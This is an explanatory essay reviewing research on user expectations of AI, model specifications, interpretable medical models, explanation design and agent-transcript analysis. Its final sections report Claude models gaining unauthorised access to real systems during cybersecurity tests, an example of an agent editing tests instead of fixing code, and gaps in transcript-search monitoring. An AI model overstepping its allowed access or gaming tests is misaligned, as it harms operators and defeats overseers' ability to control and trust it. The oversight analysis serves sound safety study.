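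Users' ratings after a task are also unreliable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people matching questions before and after they used a chatbot, and concluded that their evaluations reflected their expectations more than its performance. Complaints are more informative because people usually mention what was missing.

### What users ask for after the first reply

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, extracted expectations from such complaints. From 4.8 million conversations between people and ChatGPT, they kept those with 3 to 15 turns and a substantial first reply. They excluded programming and mathematics, where the quality of a reply depends mostly on whether it is correct. A language model then read each opening request with the user's later messages and listed what the user had wanted from the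 reply. They instructed the model to leave out anything that repeated the request, asked for something new or consisted only of a literal instruction, and not to guess at preferences the user had not expressed. After people checked the results, the collection, ExpectBench, contained 12,000 requests in nine languages, with 34,876 expectations.

In one conversation, a job applicant supplied a résumé and an advertisement for a teaching post and asked for a cover letter. Seven follow-up messages came after the first draft. The applicant wanted three paragraphs, then a less grandiose tone with more fun in it, and then found the new version too excited. Later messages asked for a mention of the applicant's recent return to America from China and complained about a cold opening. The language model condensed all this into five expectations:

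- The letter should be concise.
- It should be personable, with some subtle humour.
- It should refer to specific items in the résumé.
- It should mention the return from China and the applicant's eagerness to start life in America.
- That story should fit into the rest of the letter.

Li and colleagues gave six models only the opening requests and had GPT-4o grade each reply against each expectation, from 1 (not satisfied at all) to 5 (fully satisfied). On a sample of 283 expectations, its grades had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human graders. GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, and it had the highest average, 2.72. The other five, all much smaller, averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. The replies scored highest on coherence and consistency, and lowest on practicality, versatility and compliance with the user's constraints.

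The models also had to predict the expectations from the request alone. Coverage measures the fraction of a user's actual expectations that appear among the model's guesses, averaged over all requests. A model that predicted two of the applicant's five expectations would score 0.4 on that request. Users had 2.91 expectations on average, but even with ten guesses per request, the strongest model covered only around 40% of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models disappoint users mainly because they fail to infer what users value. A small add-on they trained to give a model a numerical hint about the likely expectations raised one model's average from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50.

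The low scores probably make the models look worse than they are. ExpectBench contains only conversations in which the user asked for something more, so it leaves out every request that the first reply satisfied. The tested models also never saw the messages that the expectations came from. A human writer could not have known that this applicant wanted a joke. A good writer might have asked, but a benchmark that grades a single reply has no obvious way to credit a sensible question. GPT-4o and the smaller models were also well behind the best available when the study appeared in July 2026. The results are better evidence that users leave much of what they want out of their requests than of how often current models fail to meet their expectations.

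The conversation casts doubt on another of Li and colleagues' assumptions, that the applicant had these preferences in mind from the beginning. The applicant asked for more personality, got it, and decided that it was too much. If they had to read a draft to know how much humour they wanted, they had no settled expectation to extract beforehand.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the same thing among professionals. Nine practitioners used a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. They added a criterion when they met a fault they had not foreseen, and reinterpreted existing criteria as they read more outputs. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that some criteria depend on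 the particular outputs a person has seen, so nobody could write them all down in advance.

Nine people are too few to show how common the drift is, but it affects any fixed list of expectations. A list written before seeing outputs will miss things, and unless graders go back and revise their early grades, those may follow a different standard from the later ones. A list based on one model's outputs may also fit another model badly. For example, "less grandiose" was a reaction to a particular draft, and a model that writes plainly would satisfy it without understanding anything about the applicant.

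### How people reason and what they ask

Interviews can show how people think about a task before they see a model's output. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) used interviews to design explanations for a system that detects fake product reviews. Ten university-educated people judged real and fake reviews while thinking aloud. They tended to trust short, plain reviews and those that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, repeated recommendations and studio-quality photographs.

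The researchers gave ChatGPT these cues in a prompt and instructed it to classify a review as real or fake, name at least two or three cues, state how a reader would perceive each one, and explain how that affected the verdict. They used a second prompt to turn the result into a short explanation for shoppers. In the explanation for one review of a children's product, ChatGPT pointed out that the reviewer claimed to have bought the product both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday. Naveed and colleagues compared these explanations with a common alternative that highlights the words that most influenced a conventional classifier.

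In the comparison, 166 people saw both kinds of explanation for six reviews and rated their preference from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The averages were 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for lower mental effort. Satisfaction and understanding correlated at 0.99, so most of the scales probably measured one overall preference.

That preference is clear, but it does not show that the interviews helped. No participant saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written without the interview findings, so people may just prefer sentences to coloured words. Naveed and colleagues also showed only reviews that ChatGPT had classified correctly, and they did not test faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what caused the output. These limits matter because the cues people rely on can be wrong. One interviewee had believed that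 fake reviews were long and polished until the examples showed otherwise, and an explanation based on that belief would appeal most to people who already held it.

Other researchers have collected the questions that people ask about AI systems, so that designers can check whether an explanation answers them. Liao and colleagues published the best-known collection, the XAI Question Bank, in 2020. It has 49 questions in nine categories, including why the system gave an output, why it did not give another, and what would happen if the input changed. They developed it by interviewing 20 designers at IBM, who described users' needs from experience.

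*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) checked the bank against what users said. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an AI image-search tool, thinking aloud without being prompted to ask for explanations. The researchers then matched their remarks to the bank's 49 questions and had to add 11 more. The art historians wanted to know what a button did, which museum a picture came from, whether the system was learning from them and who was responsible for it. Few of the added questions concern the inside of a model, and the original bank had no category for the user interface.

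Sipos and colleagues still found the bank useful, but they had trouble applying it consistently. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and needed long discussions to separate such questions. The bank will probably grow beyond sixty questions, since the additions came from one profession using one tool.

### Rules that developers publish

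A developer can also tell people what to expect, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document is mainly for human readers, and that a clear public target helps them tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature."

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, apply no matter what a user or business customer asks. Defaults apply until someone changes them. For example, a model should not normally be abusive, but it should generally comply if a user asks it to "roast" them. The document also includes worked examples of borderline cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without demanding an ethical justification.

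Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, also contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it relies more on explaining values and the reasons for them. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read. Few users will have studied either document. Both record what the companies intend, so people can hold the companies to those intentions even if users want something different.

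Rules like these can conflict or leave gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. After adding versions that leaned towards one value or the other and filtering the results, they had more than 410,000 requests.

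Twelve models from four companies answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For a set of models $M$, the disagreement on request $x$ is

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\right),$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high. To reach that level, at least two models must differ by three points, which is the distance from strongly favouring a value to being neutral about it. The idea is that clear rules should lead models trained on them to similar answers, so wide disagreement points to places where the rules are unclear.

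They tested this on five OpenAI models, because OpenAI's was the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification. The judges faulted all five models' answers to 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and to 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. In some of these cases, the rules conflicted. Answering a risky question from someone who may be a researcher can break a safety rule, but refusing can break the rule to "assume best intentions".

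Other cases exposed gaps. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but all the answers counted as compliant.

Pairs of judges agreed with each other on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm, and the model replied with a simplified teaching example. One judge passed the answer because it revealed nothing confidential, while another faulted it for giving financial advice without suggesting the user consult a professional. Both judges had the full text of the rules, but it was not enough to determine which of them was right.

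These results are good evidence that the Model Spec contained contradictions and gaps, but the percentages do not measure how many. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force conflicts, so the requests do not represent ordinary use. If all five models fail, the cause may be the rules or a flaw the models share from similar training. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a tension between that rule and factual accuracy, but the models may just have failed to follow the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that the document cannot cover every situation and that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

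Developers have started to test for such failures. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report results for each behaviour in the rules, at release and afterwards. Each result needs a date because the rules change. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model can therefore fail to follow a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI says this accounts for a small part of the improvement it has measured from older models to newer ones.

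## When a person and a model disagree, how can they find out which is wrong?

Checking a model against a written expectation shows where the two differ, but not which is wrong. Hong and colleagues proposed that interpretability tools should help people state what they expect, notice where the model departs from it, get more evidence about the difference, and then debug or change the model. Getting the right evidence is usually the hardest of these steps. Some expectations are false, like the client beliefs that one consultant called "superstition", so the last step must sometimes be to change the person's mind instead of the model.

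### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Their neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.)

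The researchers also tried a model made of readable rules, which had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors would expect the opposite. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule was therefore true of the data. If $x$ describes a patient and $a$ the care they received, a model trained on past cases estimates

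$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, a).$$

Suppose 90% of asthmatic patients went to intensive care, where 5% died, and the other 10% had ordinary care, where 30% died. The overall death rate is 0.045 + 0.03, or 7.5%. This is the correct rate for patients under the care they got, but the hospital needed to know how many would die if it sent them home. If it sent them home because of the 7.5% figure, it would be withdrawing the treatment that produced that rate.

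The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could read and change.

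Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a generalised additive model, extended to include some pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of death, and each $f_j$ is a curve a doctor can look at. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy by comparison.

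The asthma term again lowered the risk. Because the terms are added together, an expert can correct one without changing the others. If asthma contributes −0.3, and a patient's other terms and the constant $\beta_0$ add up to −2.2, the model predicts a 7.6% chance of death. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and setting it to +0.3 raises the prediction to 13%.

The plots also exposed problems nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma, and the original researchers had missed both. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. Predicted risk also fell after age 100, but when Caruana and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients,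 the results for the very old varied so much that the risk might not fall at all.

### Editing the model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale et al., 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make such corrections without writing code. The user selects part of a feature's curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall steadily, or remove its effect. After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects, and shows which other characteristics the affected patients share.

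A physician on the research team used it on a model that predicted which children would need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, trained on data from 26,564 children, had learned that risk dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked, which delayed treatment until after the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip, worried that a child with a temperature in that range might die, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

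The team kept some features that looked irregular. The risk curve for fast breathing had a plateau, which probably reflected a real pattern, because many children with asthma or bronchiolitis breathe moderately fast without having sepsis. A straight line would have removed the plateau, so the physician required only that the curve never fall, which changed it much less.

The team removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. They called this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. Removing the asthma data and retraining would have been less reliable, because the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease could have absorbed part of the pattern. They also raised the predicted risk of patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, which is two patients in the sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 patients,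 a disproportionate number of them women, so those two were 7% of the group. A harmful edit to a small group could reduce overall accuracy just as little.

Wang and colleagues give examples of experts bringing a model into line with clinical knowledge. They did not measure patient outcomes, so the examples cannot show that the experts were right each time.

### Testing a doubtful expectation

Someone who is unsure of an expectation can train the model twice on the same data, with and without the corresponding constraint, and compare the errors on cases held out of training. A small difference may be due to chance. To check, they can count the cases that only one of the two models gets right. If the constraint makes no real difference, these $n$ cases should split about evenly between the models, and a gap of more than about $2\sqrt{n}$ between the two counts would be surprising.

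Suppose that, out of 4,352 test cases, the constrained model alone is right on 35 and the unconstrained model alone on 65. The gap of 30 exceeds $2\sqrt{100} = 20$, so the constraint has probably reduced accuracy, although the error rate has risen by only 0.7 percentage points. The next step is to read the 65 cases. They may contain recording errors, or belong to a group that the rule overlooked, such as classic cars under a rule that older cars are worth less. If they look ordinary and correctly recorded, the belief behind the constraint is probably false.

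In the asthma case, the held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and got the same intensive care. A constraint that asthma never lowers risk would therefore probably have increased the error, and this test would have favoured the dangerous model. More data of the same kind would not help, because the bias comes from how hospitals treated patients. A randomised trial could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment, but it would require withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients, which would usually be unethical.

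Caruana (2017) concluded in a talk that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, is unsafe until a human expert has understood and edited it. But if experts can overrule the data whenever they think of a plausible explanation involving treatment, no evidence can correct their mistaken beliefs. Their explanation should therefore be tested too. If intensive care explains the low death rate among asthmatic patients, hospital records should show that these patients received it more often than others who were equally ill, and that those who did not receive it fared worse. If the records show neither, the doctors should doubt their explanation.

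### Learning from a chess program

In chess, when a person and a model disagree, the model is often right. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

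They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with inferior sequences it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each move $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the network's activations along the chosen sequence and $z_t^{-}$ those along an inferior one. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of the concept.

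To find concepts that could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an early version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate concept and tested it on new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because activations from grandmasters' games could reproduce those concepts as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

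| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and gain an advantage. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. A player who follows the moves can see why the grandmaster's choice was worse, without having to trust AlphaZero.

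The grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. The early version of AlphaZero was tested with such a comparison and learned more from the concept examples. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They also note that puzzles vary in difficulty, and each player saw different concepts. The study therefore supports only a proof of concept, which is how they describe it.

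Putting such ideas into words may be harder still. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers that account for its strength.

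### Why this and not that?

A doctor who asks why a model rated an asthmatic patient as low-risk probably does not want to hear that the patient's temperature is normal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people who ask why something happened (the fact) usually mean why it happened instead of something else (the foil). It also found that people expect only one or two causes, and that statistics rarely satisfy them without a cause. A doctor told that asthmatic patients die less often would still be puzzled until they learned that hospitals send these patients to intensive care.

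People often leave the foil unspoken, so a system that explains itself this way has to guess it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built one for choosing an exercise to suit a person's fitness, goals and preferences. They trained one model on an expert's choices and another on those of laypeople. The lay model supplied the foil, the wrong answer that people were most likely to give. The system then computed

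$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}}),$$

where $g$ lists how well exercise $y$ suits person $x$ in each respect, $w$ holds the expert's weights, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Suppose the weighted scores for intensity, goal and setting are (−1, 3, 1) for running and (0, 1, 1) for pilates. The difference is (−1, 2, 0). The explanation would mention that running serves the person's goal better and that the intensity of pilates suits their fitness better. It would leave out the setting, where the two score the same. GPT-4 turned these differences into sentences and added background facts, for example that cardiovascular exercise helps with weight loss.

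In an experiment, 628 people chose among seven exercises for fictitious characters. They did five tasks alone, 14 with the help assigned to their group, and five more alone. One group saw explanations that contrasted the recommended exercise with the one they were predicted to choose. After adjustment for earlier scores, this group did significantly better on the last five tasks than people who had seen only reasons for the recommendation, and their decisions while they had help were no less accurate. Their advantage over people who saw the recommendation contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise was only marginally significant, so it is less clear that predicting the person's choice well matters. Participants who chose first and then saw the recommendation contrasted with their own answer learned about as much, but felt less competent and less free to decide.

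Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only within one session. They also designed the simulated AI to err in 28.6% of cases. In those cases, it recommended the most likely human mistake and contrasted it with the next most likely one. A contrastive explanation can therefore distinguish between two wrong answers without showing that both are wrong. It helps people see where they and the model differ, but they still need evidence about which is right.

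### Gathering the views of a few busy experts

Several experts may have to judge that evidence, and they are rarely free at the same time. Hong and colleagues suggested applications that let each expert comment when convenient, with meetings kept for the difficult cases. They knew of methods for pooling answers from large online crowds, but none designed for a small group of specialists.

The order in which experts see information matters too. A physician interviewed by Hong and colleagues said that, with the models he knew of, a person always reads the case before the computer gives its recommendation, so that the recommendation cannot bias them. The same precaution makes sense for colleagues' opinions, so each expert could record what they expect and why before seeing the model's or anyone else's conclusion.

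GAM Changer saves every edit to a model as a separate version, with the time and a note of the reason, and users can restore any earlier version. One data scientist thought this history would help when writing documentation for auditors. But the physicians' edits that Wang and colleagues describe came from live video calls, so the tool's value to experts working at different times is untested.

A shared record should keep disagreements visible instead of averaging them. If one doctor leaves the asthma term at −0.3, another sets it to zero and a third raises it to +0.3, the average of zero makes it look as though all three wanted to remove the effect.

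Recording only the edits would also leave out the reasons for them. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of repaying loans. One of the five left it in place, and another would not raise the scores without consulting finance experts. Two made identical edits to raise the scores, but for different reasons. One argued that other features, such as the number of open accounts, already captured inexperience. This factual claim could be tested by retraining the model with the edit as a constraint, because the error should hardly rise if the other features carry the same information. The other did not want people to be penalised for having no debt. That is a value judgement, so a rise in error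 would not refute it.

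## How can a model's behaviour be summarised for people who did not build it?

The data scientists who edited the loan model could see and discuss each of its curves. Most people who depend on a model get a much shorter summary, whose author had to choose what to leave out. Readers usually can't tell whether the omitted cases resembled the ones they saw.

The person writing a summary is often badly placed to choose what to include. Builders described this "curse of knowledge" to Hong and colleagues, and it is easiest to see when one team hands a model to another. Suppose an engineer has worked for months on a program that identifies birds, and knows that it mixes up two species of woodpecker. The hand-off note says the program is 90% accurate. The engineer thinks of the woodpeckers when reading that figure, but the new team assumes the program is wrong one time in ten on any bird. Rereading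 the note won't expose the problem, because the engineer fills in the missing detail from memory each time.

The engineer may also never have noticed the woodpeckers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, point out that designers of ordinary products know how they meant them to work, while AI developers have to test a model to find out what it has learned.

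### Choosing which moments to show

The most direct way to summarise a model's behaviour is to show a few examples of it. Researchers have developed precise ways to choose these examples for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Such an agent passes through far more states (situations at a given moment) than anyone could watch, so Amir and Amir (2018) devised an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS to select the important ones. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines the algorithm's output as a set of $k$ clips, each showing $l$ consecutive states and the agent's actions in them.

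HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A state is important if the wrong action there would lead to a much worse outcome. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. Suppose a driving agent meets four situations in this order, and the summary has room for two clips.

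| Situation | Value of best action | Value of worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Motorway exit | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Lorry brakes ahead | 45 | −40 | 85 |
| Another lorry brakes ahead | 44 | −38 | 82 |

HIGHLIGHTS first adds the empty road and the exit to the summary. The first lorry then replaces the empty road, the less important of the two, and the second lorry replaces the exit. The viewer sees two nearly identical clips of braking. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the importance of each new state with that of the most similar state in the summary, instead of the least important one. The first lorry again replaces the empty road, assuming that it looks more like the empty road than the exit. But the second lorry is now compared with the first and is less important (82 against 85), so it is not added and the exit stays.

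According to *I Don't Think So*, earlier user studies found that HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people judge what an agent could do. The paper warns, however, that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries. For example, the summaries of two driving agents might both show them braking well for lorries, even if one agent gets lost on every other journey. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the kind of measure HIGHLIGHTS uses to select situations favours extreme ones. The resulting summaries suit a safety inspector better than a passenger who wants to know what an ordinary trip is like.

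Another option is to select clips by how often the states they show occur, one of several criteria in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Viewers of those clips sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour they were supposed to notice.

HIGHLIGHTS can also omit dangers that the agent has not learned about, because it measures a state's importance using the agent's own Q-values. If an agent wrongly estimates that following a lorry too closely is harmless, its best and worst actions there will have nearly equal values, so the state will count as unimportant and be left out of the summary. To find such gaps, a reviewer needs a measure of importance that does not depend on the agent's estimates, such as a list of situations in which human drivers crash.

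### Describing where a model fails

A developer who knows a model's weak spots can tell people about them. Cabrera and colleagues call this a behaviour description, a statement of how a model performs on a particular kind of case, without explaining why. They recommend short descriptions that people can act on, and only a few of them, because people learn to ignore constant alerts. Fixing the weak spots would be better, but retraining a model to remove one often creates another.

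In one experiment, 225 online workers each classified 30 items in one of three tasks. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a warning on ten of the items. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items of one difficult kind and one of five of another. A typical warning was that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

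| Task | Items with warnings | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews: real or fake | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher (95% interval: 6 to 22 points) |
| Satellite photographs: ten classes | Cloud and glacier; meadow and golf course | No significant difference |
| Birds: ten species | Two wrens; two woodpeckers | Higher (95% interval: 0 to 16 points) |

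These comparisons measure the combined benefit of the AI and the warnings. Compared with the AI's answers alone, the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. They clearly helped with the woodpeckers, though. People could tell these apart unaided but got them wrong more often after seeing the AI's answers, and the warnings prevented that drop in accuracy.

The warnings in the hotel task should have been very useful, because there were only two possible answers. If the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed every answer with a warning and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right. Accepting every answer would have given 22, and the average in every group was below 22. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. An instruction to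 choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage. Accuracy in the group with warnings rose by about 0.6 points per item, so some people may have worked out that they should do this as they went.

Cabrera and colleagues also argue that the warnings made people rely more on the AI on items without a warning, although they do not report a significant difference between the two groups that had the AI. If the effect is real, it could be dangerous outside an experiment. Nearly all the unmarked items in the experiment were safe because the researchers had planned the errors, but real developers know only some of a model's weak spots. Users who take the absence of a warning as reassurance will miss more of the weak spots that developers don't know about.

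One participant who saw no warnings described the bird errors better than the warnings did, saying that the AI was good at the main type of bird but might get the subtype wrong. This description covers both pairs and helps a user know what to expect with other similar species.

### Captions written by a language model

The warnings did not change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey alone would have missed their effect on the woodpecker results. Ratings can also improve without evidence that people understand more.

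Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write captions for charts that explain other models. GPT-5.6 Sol worked from the finished chart and notes about the model being explained, unlike systems that turn a model's activations directly into text. Each caption stated the AI's purpose and the type of chart, explained how to read the chart and what it showed in this case, and gave an analogy and the practical implication.

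The 128 participants saw seven charts both with and without captions, and a random half saw the captioned versions first. The charts included LIME scores for a patient's heart-attack risk, a heat map of a faulty circuit board, and a "beeswarm" plot, which shows the SHAP scores for a whole dataset as coloured dots. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with captions, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The understanding score rose for every chart, and most for the circuit board. People who seldom used such charts gained more. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were much the same.

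Both scores measure how people felt, so someone who confidently misreads a chart will also agree that they understand the model. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have produced an "illusion" of understanding. Their data can't distinguish this illusion from real learning.

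Some of the trust may have come from reported gains in accuracy rather than from the charts. In their prompt, the researchers asked for any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the circuit-board caption ended with a reported rise in inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% when they used heat maps. That gives people a reason to trust the system even if they have learned nothing about reading a heat map. Showing a comparison group the performance figures without the interpretation would have separated the two effects.

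The researchers could have tested understanding by asking questions with right answers. For the circuit board, they could have asked where an inspector should look and whether the heat map identifies the type of defect (it does not). They could also have put mistakes in some captions to see whether readers caught them by looking at the chart. Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks, particularly where the stakes are high.

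### Searching agent transcripts

Agent transcripts usually contain far too much material for a reader to check. Docent, a tool made by the research organisation Transluce, helps people analyse them. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent edits the test instead of fixing the program". A language model looks for matching passages in the transcripts, and the tool groups similar matches. The user can then read a few examples from each group and go back to the original passages.

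A search like this can show that something happened much more easily than it can show that nothing else did. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts and had scanned about 141,000, but had missed a set from test runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It contained a fourth incident, which even a perfect summary of the 141,000 transcripts would have left out.

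Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the search finds every incident. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The four also came from tests built by the same company, so they are little help in judging how well the search would detect a different kind of incident.

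The first pass also excluded about 98% of the transcripts from Claude's review. Reading a random sample of those would reveal common problems but not rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one. Among 472 million transcripts, there could still be up to about 472,000 with incidents. A better test for rare events would be to plant transcripts of many different kinds of incident and count how many the search finds.

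### Documents for outsiders

People outside a company rarely see its transcripts, so they have to rely on what it publishes. A model card is a short document describing what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it performs. A system card covers the model together with its safeguards, often at much greater length. A risk report is a developer's argument that the danger from its models is acceptable.

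Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. One section covers misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. There, Anthropic lists numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This structure lets readers identify the claim they doubt, but the public version leaves out some of the evidence they would need to check it.

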